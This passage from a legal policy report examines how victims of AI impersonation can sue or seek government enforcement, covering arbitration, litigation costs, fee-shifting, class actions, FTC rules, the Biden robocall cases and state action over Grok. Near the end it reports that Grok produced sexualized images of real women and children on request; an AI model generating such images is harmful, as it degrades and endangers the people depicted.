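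These clauses mostly affect the people who were deceived, because they tend to be customers of a company in the chain. A father who sent money through a payment app may have agreed to arbitrate against the app's operator. Someone who bought a pan on Amazon because of a fake endorsement has the same problem if she wants to sue Amazon. PPC Land reports that Amazon restored arbitration and a class waiver in August 2026 and treats continued use of the site as acceptance. The person imitated usually has no contract with the company that sold or hosted the replica. But if she has an account there, a broadly worded clause may cover her claim, as X's terms covered St. Clair's.

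Courts examine how users agreed to arbitration much as Freeman did for the Texas clause. Proskauer's *Why a Transaction's Context Matters* (2025) describes a shopper who avoided both arbitration and a class waiver because the notice below the "Place Order" button was not conspicuous enough. In July 2026, however, a California judge sent a user of the property site Redfin to arbitration because the site's notice was conspicuous and its records showed an account that substantially matched him (Sandberg, *The Power of Clicking Continue*, 2026).

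Ticking a box does not always bind a user to arbitrate either. Goldman also discusses an August ruling by the Fourth Circuit about a website where tenants paid rent. The tenants had ticked a box, but the company could change the terms at any time without telling them. Applying Maryland law, the court held that the company had not really promised anything, so it could not force the tenants to arbitrate.

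A law Congress passed in 2022 lets people who allege sexual harassment or assault reject arbitration clauses and class waivers they accepted before the dispute arose, which could help many victims of explicit replicas. Whether a sexualized image from a chatbot counts as harassment depends on the law under which the victim sues. The 2022 law does not cover forum-selection clauses, so it would not have kept St. Clair's case in New York.

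### Suing under a pseudonym

Federal rules require a complaint to name the parties, but judges sometimes let a plaintiff sue under a pseudonym. In the Ninth Circuit, they weigh the harm the plaintiff fears, and whether that fear is reasonable, against fairness to the defendant and the public's interest in open courts.

In May 2026 xAI asked the court in *Doe v. X.AI* to make the plaintiffs use their real names, arguing that they had not shown that they needed pseudonyms to protect their privacy (Law360, *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al*). The judge refused on July 30, finding their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable (Kim 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*).

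St. Clair, who sued under her own name, faced the kind of treatment the others had to fear. Nolan reports that she received more of the images the more she spoke out. Commenters on X accused her of wanting Musk's money, and she lost her verified status and her share of advertising revenue there. Most victims have no public feud with the platform's owner, but if a woman sues under her own name, anyone who searches for her can learn that explicit pictures exist, including an employer who might otherwise never have heard of the fake.

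Defendants have a legitimate interest in knowing who accuses them, but a court can easily protect that interest by ordering the plaintiff to give her name to the defendant's lawyers and forbidding them to publish it. Publicity also sometimes brings forward witnesses, but this matters little when the main evidence is in the company's own records.

Courts are less sympathetic to plaintiffs who lost money and want to sue under a pseudonym. The Media Law Resource Center notes that in *Y.S. v. Doe*, a federal court in Colorado refused to let the victim of a cryptocurrency scam use one, and that at least one defendant already knew who the plaintiff was. A father who paid a scammer because he believed he was hearing his son would probably have to sue under his own name, and embarrassment will deter some people from suing.

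## What a lawsuit costs and what it can recover

A victim who has found the defendant and knows where to sue still has to pay for the case. Few suits over AI impersonation have gone far enough to show what they cost, so the best evidence is surveys of lawyers about similar disputes.

### The price of each stage

The American Intellectual Property Law Association regularly surveys its field about the cost of lawsuits. Its *Report of the Economic Survey* (2025) draws on 632 individual responses from March to May 2025. It gives the median cost in 2024 for one side of a suit, grouped by the amount at risk.

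| Stage the case reached | Trademark, under $1 million at risk | Trademark, $1 million to $10 million at risk | Copyright, under $1 million at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial case management | $15,000 | $25,000 | $8,750 |
| End of discovery and motions | $100,000 | $250,000 | $105,000 |
| End of trial and any appeal | $250,000 | $500,000 | $125,000 |
| Ended in mediation or arbitration | $50,000 | $70,000 | $60,000 |

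A false endorsement claim is a trademark claim, so the first column is the most relevant for someone whose face appeared in an advertisement. The figures are rough because only 34 people contributed to the averages for trademark suits, and 85% of survey respondents had qualified to practice patent law. The averages are also higher than the medians because some cases cost far more than most. A trademark suit with under $1 million at risk costs an average of $378,300 through trial and appeal.

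No survey measures the cost of publicity suits in state court, but *Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation* (Hannaford-Agor and Waters, 2013), a study for the National Center for State Courts, covers ordinary civil cases. In 2012, the researchers asked 312 experienced trial lawyers how many hours a typical case takes, multiplied the answers by the lawyers' hourly rates and added expert witness fees. The median cost per side through trial was $43,000 for a car accident, $91,000 for a contract dispute and $122,000 for professional malpractice. Many of the lawyers struggled to picture a typical case, and their estimates for car accidents varied widely, from about $18,000 at the 25th percentile to $109,000 at the 75th. Consumer prices have risen more than 40% since then, which would put the contract figure at about $130,000 today.

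In every type of case, trial took between a third and half of the hours, and discovery between a fifth and a quarter. Most plaintiffs can therefore save a lot by settling before trial. Plaintiffs in AI cases have a harder time saving on discovery, because the evidence they need is often in the defendant's files.

Most people cannot afford anything close to these sums. Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap* (2022), which draws on a survey of about 5,000 adults by NORC at the University of Chicago, found that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems. Of those who did not seek help for at least one problem, 46% gave worry about cost as a reason. The survey covered every kind of civil problem, including evictions and debts, so it is only indirect evidence about impersonation. People are probably even less likely to hire a lawyer over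 a fake video than over losing their home.

### What a winner receives

What a plaintiff can recover depends on which claim she wins. The table adds copyright for comparison.

| Claim | Minimum award | Other money | Who pays the winner's lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California section 3344 | $750 | Actual loss if higher, plus the defendant's profits from the use; punitive damages possible | The loser, whichever side that is |
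| California common law | None | Actual loss; punitive damages possible | The winner |
| New York section 51 | None | Damages for the injury; punitive damages for knowing use | The winner |
| Lanham Act, false endorsement | None | The defendant's profits and the plaintiff's loss, which the judge can triple | The winner, except in exceptional cases |
| New York section 349 | $50 | Actual loss if higher; up to $1,000 for deliberate violations | The judge can make a losing defendant pay |
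| New York section 350 | $500 | Actual loss if higher; up to $10,000 for deliberate violations | The judge can make a losing defendant pay |
| Copyright, if registered in time | $750 per work | Up to $30,000 per work, or $150,000 if willful, without proof of loss | The judge can make either loser pay |

California's $750 minimum is of limited use because it may not apply separately to each unauthorized use. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a company put a former employee's name on 14,060 certificates of authenticity without his consent. He asked for $750 per certificate, more than $10 million in all, but a California appeals court allowed him a single $750. On that reading, a voice actor whose cloned voice is used in thousands of customers' videos would also get one minimum award.

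She could ask for the defendant's profits instead. Under Section 3344, she has to prove only the gross revenue from the use, and the defendant must prove its expenses. But it may be hard to say how much of a subscription service's revenue comes from one voice among hundreds. Lovo told Lehrman and Sage that sales of their clones were "negligible". Her own loss may also be small, since Oetken records that voice-over projects pay between hundreds and thousands of dollars.

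Section 3344 requires courts to award legal fees to the winning side, even when that is the defendant. Kierin Kirby, the singer of the band Deee-Lite, sued Sega over a video-game character that she said copied her look and catchphrase. She lost because the character was transformative, and in 2006 an appeals court upheld an order that she pay $608,000 of Sega's legal fees. A plaintiff who relies only on California's common-law claim avoids that risk but has no right to recover her own fees if she wins.

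Under the Lanham Act, judges usually call a case exceptional when one side took an unusually weak position or litigated unreasonably. A seller who knowingly faked an endorsement might meet that test. But a plaintiff deciding whether to sue cannot count on recovering fees, and a defendant can ask for them under the same rule.

Famous plaintiffs can do much better. In 1990 a jury decided that the snack company Frito-Lay had deliberately imitated the singer Tom Waits in a radio commercial. It awarded him $375,000 in compensation, with $100,000 for the market value of his services, $200,000 for his distress, since he had publicly refused to do commercials, and the rest for harm to his reputation. The jury added $2 million in punitive damages, and the Ninth Circuit upheld these sums in 1992. A teacher could ask for the same kinds of damages, but the jury would have no licensing fee to start from,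 and damages for her distress alone may not cover her legal fees.

### The arithmetic of one case

Suppose a regional company uses an AI clone of a voice actor's voice in an advertisement, and she loses $20,000 of work (D). She has a 60% chance of winning (p), and each side would spend $100,000 (C), the median for a small trademark suit that reaches the end of discovery and motions. These assumptions are fairly favorable to her. In *The Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts*, another study from the National Center for State Courts, the median judgment in injury cases was $6,000.

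If each side pays its own lawyers, her expected result is pD − C. Her expected damages (pD) are $12,000, and she will spend $100,000 (C) whether or not she wins, so her expected loss is $88,000.

Under two-way fee-shifting, she pays neither side's lawyers if she wins and both sides' lawyers if she loses. Her expected result is pD − (1 − p) × 2C, a loss of $68,000. The rule helps her only because she is more likely to win than lose. With a 40% chance of winning, she would expect to lose $112,000 under two-way shifting and $92,000 if each side paid its own lawyers. Under one-way shifting, she never pays the defendant's lawyers, so her expected result is pD − (1 − p)C, and her expected loss falls from $68,000 to $28,000.

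All three results are negative, so fee-shifting alone does not make this case worth bringing. If a statute also let her recover $150,000 in statutory damages instead of her $20,000, she could expect to gain $50,000 under one-way fee-shifting. She would break even at about $67,000 in statutory damages.

These figures hold only if the defendant pays what the court orders. If the plaintiff's chance of collecting a judgment she has won is q, her winnings, including any fee award, must be multiplied by q, while her own spending stays the same.

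| Rule | Defendant certain to pay | Even chance of collecting |
|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own lawyers | −$88,000 | −$94,000 |
| Two-way fee-shifting | −$68,000 | −$104,000 |
| One-way fee-shifting | −$28,000 | −$64,000 |
| One-way fee-shifting and $150,000 in statutory damages | +$50,000 | −$25,000 |

Two-way fee shifting is now the worst rule for the plaintiff. An insolvent defendant will not pay her fees, but if she loses, a defendant that has spent $100,000 will certainly try to collect from her. Even under the most generous rule, suing is worthwhile only if she has at least a two-thirds chance of collecting, and her chance of collecting from an anonymous scammer is close to zero.

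A suit costs much less if the defendant never answers. But a plaintiff who spent $15,000 to get a $20,000 default judgment would need a 75% chance of collecting it to break even, and defendants who ignore lawsuits are rarely that likely to pay.

The model leaves out the value of an injunction, which matters to real plaintiffs. A plaintiff who mainly wants the advertisement to stop might sue at a loss, but without fee-shifting she would have to value a court order at nearly $147,000 to justify the expense.

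Fee rules also affect cases that settle before reaching a judge. A solvent company that fights the case under the ordinary rule should expect to lose $112,000, including its own legal fees, so it could sensibly pay the plaintiff $20,000 to drop the suit. One-way fee shifting would raise the company's expected cost to $172,000 and make an offer more likely. The company has a reason to pay only if it thinks she can afford to continue, which also depends on the fee rule.

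### Lawyers who work for a share

Many injury victims in the United States pay their lawyers nothing in advance and give up a share of any winnings, often a third. Hannaford-Agor and Waters point out that such a lawyer compares the likely fee with the time and money the case will take. A third of a $20,000 recovery is $6,667, and a 60% chance of earning that fee is worth $4,000. The lawyer would have to put in $100,000 of work to get it. At the $525 an hour that intellectual-property lawyers charged on average in 2024, $4,000 pays for less than eight hours.

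To break even on a one-third share, the lawyer would need a case with $500,000 in damages at the same odds of winning. Statutory damages of $150,000 and one-way fee shifting would not quite be enough. Even if the contract gave the lawyer the court-ordered fee as well as a third of the damages, the case would be worth $90,000 to the lawyer, less than the value of the work. A lawyer might still take the case in the hope of settling early, or because winning could attract other clients.

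According to AIPLA, intellectual-property lawyers billed about 1% of their services in 2024 on contingency, meaning for a share of any money recovered. That figure understates how often they would take a lawsuit on those terms, because much of their work is patent applications, which produce no winnings to share.

### Courts for small claims

A victim with a modest loss can instead go to small-claims court, where fees are low and the procedure is simple. An individual can claim up to $12,500 in California, where lawyers generally may not appear at the hearing, and up to $10,000 in New York City. If a gym altered a woman's photograph for its flyers, she could ask for the $750 minimum under section 3344 without fearing that she would have to pay the gym's legal fees.

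People use these courts over misleading celebrity advertising. Atlanta Black Star's *'This Gotta Be a Joke'* (2025) describes a fan who bought basketball tickets because he thought LeBron James was about to announce his retirement. The announcement turned out to be a cognac commercial, and the fan sued James in Los Angeles for several hundred dollars. No AI was involved, but someone who bought a product because of a fake endorsement could bring a similar claim against a seller with a known address.

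Small claims courts suit few victims of impersonation, however. They rarely have the power to order anyone to take down a video. California's don't allow discovery before the hearing, so a plaintiff cannot make a company disclose how it made a voice. They also generally cannot hear a case against a defendant who is outside the state and has no agent there to accept the papers. The voice actor with $20,000 in losses would have to give up $7,500 of her claim to sue in one.

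The Copyright Claims Board, a tribunal inside the U.S. Copyright Office, has heard small copyright cases since 2022. It can award up to $30,000, filing costs $100, and the parties do not need lawyers. But it hears only copyright disputes, so a victim can use it only if she owns the copyright in the photograph or recording that someone altered. She cannot bring a claim there against someone who lives abroad. A defendant can also end the case by opting out within 60 days, and he has a strong reason to do so if he knows she cannot afford federal court.

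Congress could let the board hear claims about digital replicas. This would help most against defendants who would rather settle a small dispute cheaply than risk a federal suit, as a small advertising agency might, but it would not help against defendants who hide.

A victim who owns a registered copyright can seek much more money in an ordinary court. *Engineer sues Cassie Millz over gym clip in 3.3m-view transition Reel* (Rijo, 2026) describes a suit over a real gym video that an online creator allegedly reposted as footage of herself before her gender transition. The engineer in the video may be able to claim up to $150,000 because the copyright is registered. If the creator had instead used AI to put the engineer's face on another man's body, he might have had no copyright claim, and the minimum damages under section 3344 would have been $750.

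### Class actions

A class action spreads the cost of one suit over many people. A well-known example in publicity law is *Fraley v. Facebook*, which users brought in 2011 under section 3344. When a user clicked "Like" on a company's page, Facebook showed the user's name and photograph to friends beside the company's advertisement. The judge allowed the claim to proceed because a friend's recommendation has value to advertisers.

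The class suing Facebook had about 150 million members. At $750 in damages each, Facebook could have owed more than $112 billion, which no judge was likely to order. It settled for $20 million and promised users more control over how it used their names. The roughly 600,000 people who filed claims got $15 each, an amount nobody would have sued over alone. But the settlement came to about 13 cents per class member, too little to discourage a large company.

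Illinois law allows larger recoveries. Its publicity statute sets a minimum of $1,000, and its biometric privacy law allows $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The biometric law covers companies that collect face scans or voiceprints without written consent, which could include some companies that clone voices. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit brought under that law over face recognition in photographs. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery per company, because businesses had faced damages for every scan.

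Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, could not pay statutory damages on that scale. In 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the class a 23% stake in the company. The result is odd because people who objected to the company's existence now gain if it prospers. But a class can collect only what the defendant has, so its lawyers could have won a huge judgment and recovered little of it.

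Class actions work when a company has treated many people the same way, as Lovo allegedly did with voice actors, but they do not fit most impersonation. If a thousand strangers each use the same app to fake a classmate, the pictures, the harm and the users all differ, and a judge may find that the cases have too little in common. In federal court, every class member who receives money must have suffered a concrete injury under the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, so an actor whose clone sat unused in a voice library might not qualify. A company can also put a class waiver in its terms of service.

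### Insurance, free lawyers and letters

Companies can buy crime insurance that covers losses when employees are tricked into sending money, though often with a low limit for that kind of loss. A few insurers sell similar cover to households. Insurance that pays for an ordinary person to bring a lawsuit is rare in the United States.

The defendant's insurance matters to the person imitated because it can make a small business able to pay. Standard business policies cover some claims over advertising, but since January 2026 insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI. California also does not allow insurance to cover willful wrongs, so a plaintiff there who proves that a small agency cloned her on purpose may be unable to collect from its insurer.

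Free lawyers are scarce. Legal aid groups funded by the Legal Services Corporation turn away 49% of the eligible people who seek their help, according to *LSC says $2 billion needed to address low-income Americans' unmet civil legal needs*. In 2026, a single person must earn $19,950 or less to qualify, which excludes most people with a full-time job. Federal rules also bar these groups from class actions, and usually from cases that a private lawyer might take for a fee.

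Volunteer lawyers and law-school clinics take some cases, especially those involving explicit images. The Cyber Civil Rights Legal Project, which the law firm K&L Gates set up in 2014, has represented victims for free. These programs can write to a website or get a protective order against a former partner. A few hours of that work may help a victim more than a lawsuit would. The programs are too small to handle many cases that need discovery.

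A demand letter is the cheapest step that involves a lawyer. In July 2025, LeBron James's lawyers sent one to the makers of a tool for generating videos of basketball players, including some that showed James pregnant. 404 Media's *LeBron James' Lawyers Send Cease-and-Desist to AI Company* called it one of the first known times that a major celebrity had threatened an AI company for enabling such images.

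A letter works best when the recipient believes a suit will follow. A business has to take a letter from James seriously but may not answer one from a teacher. Sending a letter also carries a small risk, because the recipient can sue first and ask a court it chooses to declare that it did nothing wrong.

### When the plaintiff pays

A plaintiff can also have to pay the defendant's legal fees under an anti-SLAPP law. A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit meant mainly to make a critic spend money. Most states now have laws against such suits. In California, the defendant can file a motion soon after the suit begins to strike any claim that arises from speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then produce evidence that she will probably win, and discovery normally stops until the judge rules. If she fails, she must pay the defendant's legal fees, but if she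 succeeds, she recovers her own only if the motion was frivolous.

This law ended a suit by the actress Olivia de Havilland against the television network FX, which had portrayed her in a series without her permission. The trial judge let the case proceed, but in 2018 an appeals court reversed that decision, ordered the judge to strike the suit and made her liable for FX's legal fees.

California's anti-SLAPP law makes it harder to sue over a digital replica than over a portrayal like the one de Havilland challenged. Anyone could watch the series and judge the portrayal. A singer who claims that a company trained a model on her voice may need the company's records to prove it, but she has to oppose the anti-SLAPP motion before she can get them, unless the judge finds good cause to allow limited discovery. Even if she defeats the motion, she could have to pay the defendant's attorney's fees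 if she also sued under section 3344 and loses.

Defenders of these laws reply that lawsuits are also expensive for defendants. A comedian who makes an obvious AI parody of a senator may have a 90% chance of winning, but winning after discovery would still cost about $100,000, so most comedians would take the video down when they received the senator's first letter. The fee rule gives lawyers a reason to defend the comedian for free and makes the senator think before suing.

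An anti-SLAPP motion seems like the right response to a suit over parody or news, and California's anti-SLAPP law already excludes much of the speech that should not get this protection. The law generally does not protect a business that makes claims about its own products to its customers, so a company that sells diet pills with a cloned spokesperson can seldom use it. It also should not protect a cruel recording that a neighbor makes out of a private grudge, because the grudge is not a public issue.

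The difficult cases lie between these, such as a realistic clone of a local official in a monetized podcast. The plaintiff in such a case has to guess how a judge will classify the speech, and a wrong guess is expensive. The risk is lower in New York because a defendant recovers fees only if the suit had no substantial basis in fact and law. Federal courts disagree about whether these state laws apply in federal court. The Ninth Circuit applies much of California's law, but the Second Circuit refused to apply it in 2020.

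### Who has sued or won a change

The costs help explain which victims have acted so far.

| Person imitated | Fake | What the person did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Carlin's estate | Comedy special in the dead comedian's voice | Sued in January 2024 | Settlement within months; the makers removed the special |
| Scarlett Johansson | ChatGPT voice that she thought resembled hers | Lawyers sent two letters in May 2024 | OpenAI withdrew the voice |
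| Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage | Voice clones for sale | Letter in 2023, suit in 2024 | Several claims survived a motion to dismiss |
| LeBron James | Advertisement for a betting app | Letter, then suit, in November 2026 | The company removed its own posts; suit pending |
| Brand ambassador for EBY | Partially nude video | Sued | No known ruling |
| Emily Schuman | At least three advertisements | Complained to Meta | One advertisement came down after weeks |

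George Carlin's estate sued Dudesy, a podcast that had released an hour of new jokes in an imitation of his voice. Chauvet and Jarquin (2024), in *How Suit Over an AI George Carlin May Lead to Legislation*, explain that California's statute on dead people's publicity rights exempts audiovisual works, which gave Dudesy a possible defense. But the estate also claimed copyright in five decades of Carlin's routines and accused Dudesy of copying them to train its software. It could therefore threaten a second, well-established claim, which Scarlett Johansson did not have. After the suit began, a spokesperson for Dudesy said that a human had written the whole script. The settlement barred the podcast from using Carlin's voice or likeness without permission, and any financial terms are secret.

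Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026) reports that PlayVision, a startup, named its sports-betting research app Bron, after James's nickname, and advertised it with a replica of him, including his tattoos and voice, scrolling through bets in a locker room. His lawyers wrote to PlayVision on November 5. The company took the advertisement off its own accounts and promised to rename the app, but reposts stayed online and the name had not changed when James sued on November 17.

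LeBron James is suing over both publicity rights and trademarks, according to CBS News' *LeBron James sues makers of AI sports-betting app* (2026). He wants the company's earnings, punitive damages and the market value of his endorsement, which Inquisitr says is usually tens of millions of dollars. If D is $10 million and p is still 0.6, his expected award is $6 million, so spending $500,000 or even $2 million makes sense. The weak point is q, since PlayVision only began in 2025 and may have far less money than a court would award.

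The lawsuit may even have suited PlayVision. His media adviser told a reporter he was sure the company had wanted a legal threat to create a story. A fine or settlement could cost an unknown app less than a normal advertising campaign. If so, only damages well above the cost of a license would deter the next startup.

The other two cases involve people with much smaller audiences. According to Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake*, a lifestyle influencer who had agreed to promote the underwear company EBY accuses it of posting a video showing an AI replica of her partially nude. Her case is unusually easy to start because she knew whom to sue and already had a business relationship with the company, though EBY may argue that she had agreed to some use of her image.

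Several unrelated advertisers used fakes of Schuman, a blogger with more than 500,000 Instagram followers. SmarterArticles' *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, describes one that showed her holding a weight-loss drug for a telehealth company. She and her manager pressed Meta for weeks before it removed that advertisement, and another for cosmetics was still running. There is no report that she has sued anyone.

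These six cases show that a letter or complaint can get an identifiable American company to withdraw a fake quickly, but that even James cannot recall copies that other people have posted. They do not show how often such steps work, because journalists report on celebrities and dramatic lawsuits, companies often keep settlements secret, and victims whose letters get no reply have no result to announce.

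The six press stories also do not prove that fame is necessary. The voters who received the fake Biden calls were not famous, and they sued alongside an established advocacy group. The women in *Doe v. X.AI* have a class-action firm. All of them found someone else to bear the cost, which suggests that money may matter more than fame. But the six stories are not enough to separate the two, because famous victims are usually also rich.

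A better test would start from complaints rather than lawsuits. A researcher could take a random sample of the harassment and stalking complaints mentioning AI that the FBI received in 2025, pick out those that involved a replica of a real person, and find out how many victims spoke to a lawyer, how many of those lawyers took the case, and how many fakes were removed. No published study appears to have done this.

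## Enforcement by federal agencies and state attorneys general

A victim who cannot afford a lawsuit can complain to a government agency, which uses its own lawyers and charges nothing. The main federal agency for this is the FTC. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive.

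Victims cannot sue under section 5 of the FTC Act, and they cannot force the FTC to sue, because courts almost never review an agency's decision not to bring a case. Section 5 also covers only commerce, so it does not reach a neighbor who posts a cruel recording for free.

### Getting money back after *AMG Capital*

For about four decades, the FTC sued fraudsters in federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets judges issue permanent injunctions. Judges also used it to order refunds. One judge ordered the payday lender Scott Tucker and his companies to pay $1.27 billion for misleading borrowers about what their loans would cost. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that award in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) because section 13(b) mentions injunctions and not money.

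The FTC now has two main ways to get money for consumers. One is to bring a case before its own administrative judge, win an order, and then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This can take years, and a scammer can spend the money in the meantime.

The FTC can use the faster route only if the defendant broke an FTC rule about a specific practice, or one of certain other statutes. It can then go straight to court for refunds and ask the judge to freeze the defendant's assets. It can also seek civil penalties for knowing violations, up to a 2025 maximum of $53,088 per violation.

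### The impersonation rule

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, in force since April 2024, prohibits falsely posing as a government body, a business, or an official or agent of either. It also prohibits false claims of affiliation with them, including endorsement by them.

The rule does not mention AI, but it covers some AI impersonation. Scammers who put an AI replica of a company's finance chief on a video call are posing as an officer of a business. The fake Swift giveaway is probably covered too, because the advertisement falsely suggested that Le Creuset was behind it. Imitating Swift herself does not obviously violate the rule, unless a court treats her as a business.

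The FTC's impersonation rule does not cover a scammer who calls a father in his son's cloned voice, because the son is neither a government official nor a company. If an accomplice then joins the call posing as a court officer to collect the bail money, the accomplice has broken the rule. The FTC could still sue over the son's voice under section 5 of the FTC Act, but that claim alone would not let it go straight to court for a refund.

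Section 521 of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 banking law, partly fills this gap by prohibiting people from tricking bank customers into revealing their account information. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, notes that the FTC used it alongside the impersonation rule against a debt-relief business accused of targeting older people and veterans. The section would help if the father read out his passcode, but not if he only sent the money.

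### Cases under the rule

By June 2026 the FTC had brought a dozen cases under the rule and obtained more than $70 million for consumers. The largest payment probably came from MediaAlpha, which agreed to pay $45 million. The company used sites that allegedly looked official to collect the contact details of people looking for health insurance. According to FTC (2026) testimony to the Senate, MediaAlpha and another such company must pay a total of $145 million.

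The case against American Tax Service shows how far a judgment can exceed what the defendants pay. The FTC and Nevada accused the company of posing as the tax authorities, in writing and by phone, to sell help with tax debts. The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026) reports a judgment of $77.7 million, which the court will suspend for the individual defendants once they pay about $309,262. In its case list, the FTC values the cash and assets the defendants must hand over at nearly $10 million, about 13% of the judgment.

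The other cases the FTC named in June concern a money-making scheme (Click Profit), collection of nonexistent debts (Blackstone Legal), debt relief (Accelerated Debt Settlement) and health plans (Innovative Partners, sued in April 2026). As the agency describes them, none involved a cloned voice or face. They resemble older frauds in which a company with an American bank account pretends to be the government or a bank. An anonymous caller using a cloned voice is harder for both the FTC and private plaintiffs to find.

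In the rule's first year, the FTC also used it to shut down 13 websites that posed as the agency, according to its April 2025 summary.

### The proposal to cover individuals

On the day it finalized the rule, the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals. It said that AI deepfakes threatened to "turbocharge" this kind of fraud, and mentioned the harm to the people imitated as well as to those deceived. The proposal would also have made companies liable for supplying goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, someone would use for impersonation. This could have covered a company that kept selling voice clones to a customer it had reason to suspect.

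In April 2024, the consumer group Truth in Advertising told the FTC, in comments on its impersonation scams proposal, about fake celebrity endorsements, invented dating profiles and sellers who steal people's photographs to market copied products (*FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*). The FTC held a hearing on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of president, and the proposal then stalled.

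The new leadership openly prefers lawsuits to rules. The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) describes the agency as "a cop on the beat for our markets, not to make the rules". It does not mention the proposal on individuals, but it notes that the impersonation rule came up when the White House asked the public which federal regulations to rescind or replace. In August 2026 the FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* still listed the rule among current rulemakings, without any plan or date. PRIA's *FTC Keeps Mail Scams in Check with Rule Renewal* lists a newer Federal Register document on the rule, so its status may have changed.

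Extending the rule to impersonation of individuals would help a deceived father more than the son whose voice the scammer cloned, because refunds go to people who lost money and penalties go to the Treasury. But the present rule already provides refunds to someone deceived by a fake bank employee, and there seems to be little reason to give less protection to someone deceived by a fake relative.

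### Suppliers of the tools

The FTC can act against some suppliers without a new rule, because courts have long held that a company violates section 5 if it gives others the means to deceive the public. The agency calls this "means and instrumentalities" liability. It explained its current, narrow reading of that theory in December 2025, when it canceled an order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant.

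In 2024, the FTC accused Rytr of offering a feature that could write thousands of fake customer reviews. The complaint did not identify any published false review. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the feature. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* now says that the complaint described nothing illegal. The order recognizes three situations in which a supplier can be liable: it gives sellers deceptive marketing material, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that a particular customer will use the product to break the law.

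The FTC had a weak case on those facts, and withdrawing it was defensible. But the order does not protect every voice-cloning company. Voice generators are not inherently deceptive, since people use them for audiobooks. However, a company that keeps serving a customer after learning that he is selling pills in an actor's voice fits the third situation. The 2024 proposal used nearly the same test of knowledge, so its main effect on suppliers would have been to let the FTC seek refunds and penalties without going through an administrative proceeding.

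Chairman Andrew Ferguson compared Rytr to a maker of pencils and typewriters, tools someone could also use to write a false advertisement. The comparison fits voice cloning less well because a cloning company, unlike a pencil maker, receives a recording of the person its customer wants to copy and can ask for proof of consent.

The FTC's recent AI cases have mostly concerned sellers who exaggerate what their AI can do. In March 2026 it announced a settlement with Air AI, which it had accused of luring small businesses with false earnings claims and worthless refund guarantees (*FTC Updates*, 2026). The agency is also withdrawing a 2023 policy statement on biometric information, which includes face and voice data, because it thinks the statement discourages innovation.

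### The fake Biden calls

Several public bodies and private plaintiffs took legal action against Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the robocalls that imitated President Biden before New Hampshire's 2024 primary. Kramer had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording. He admitted what he had done, but the cases against him had different results.

The FCC acted first among the federal agencies. In May 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed a $6 million fine against Kramer, its first involving generative AI according to Fortune (2024), and it imposed the full amount that September. The fine was for violating the Truth in Caller ID Act, not for cloning Biden's voice. The Act bans displaying a false phone number with intent to defraud or cause harm, and Kramer's calls had displayed the number of a former state party leader. If he had used his own number, the FCC would have had to rely on a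 different law, such as the restrictions on calls in an "artificial" voice.

According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the FCC held Kramer responsible even though he had not dialed the calls himself, because he had written the script, ordered the voice, picked the number and directed the company that sent the calls. The FCC had fined political robocallers twice before, $10 million in 2020 and $5 million in 2023, for campaigns that did not depend on AI.

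The FCC also proposed a $2 million fine against Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the calls. Lingo had vouched for the displayed number without checking that the caller was entitled to use it. In August 2024 it settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully. The settlement may matter more than Kramer's fine, because scammers need a phone company to carry their calls, and phone companies are few and easy to find.

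New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and he could have faced decades in prison. At trial in June 2025, he said he meant the calls as a warning about AI. He also argued that the suppression law did not apply because, without the Democratic National Committee's approval, the primary was only a straw poll. Insurance Journal reports that the jury acquitted him on all 22 counts.

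In the civil suit by the three voters and the League of Women Voters, the court awarded damages and banned Kramer from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the magistrate judge replaced the plaintiffs' draft of the ban with her own because an order that merely tells someone to obey the law is too vague to enforce.

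| Action | Result | Money |
|---|---|---|
| FCC against Kramer | $6 million fine | He refuses to pay |
| FCC against Lingo | Settlement | $1 million agreed |
| State prosecution of Kramer | Acquittal | None |
| Voters and the League against Kramer | Default judgment and nationwide ban | $22,500 awarded; he refuses to pay |

The FCC cannot collect a fine by itself. Nextgov's *Mastermind behind Biden AI robocalls fined $6M by FCC* (2024) reported that Kramer had 30 days to pay before the agency would refer the matter to the Justice Department, which would have to sue him. There is no public sign that the department has sued or that Kramer has paid anyone. Even if he had paid both fines in full, the money would have gone to the Treasury, not to Biden or the woman whose number Kramer used.

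### The states and Grok

State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer-protection statutes, which usually allow them to seek refunds and penalties without the limits that *AMG Capital* put on the FTC. Since the start of 2026, their main target in AI impersonation has been Grok, the chatbot made by xAI (now called SpaceX Super Intelligence).

California opened an investigation in January 2026, after users had asked Grok for sexualized pictures of real women and children. On January 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta ordered xAI to stop and gave it five days to describe what it was doing, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). The letter cited state laws on child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit digital replicas and unfair business practices, and covered both making such images and helping others make them.

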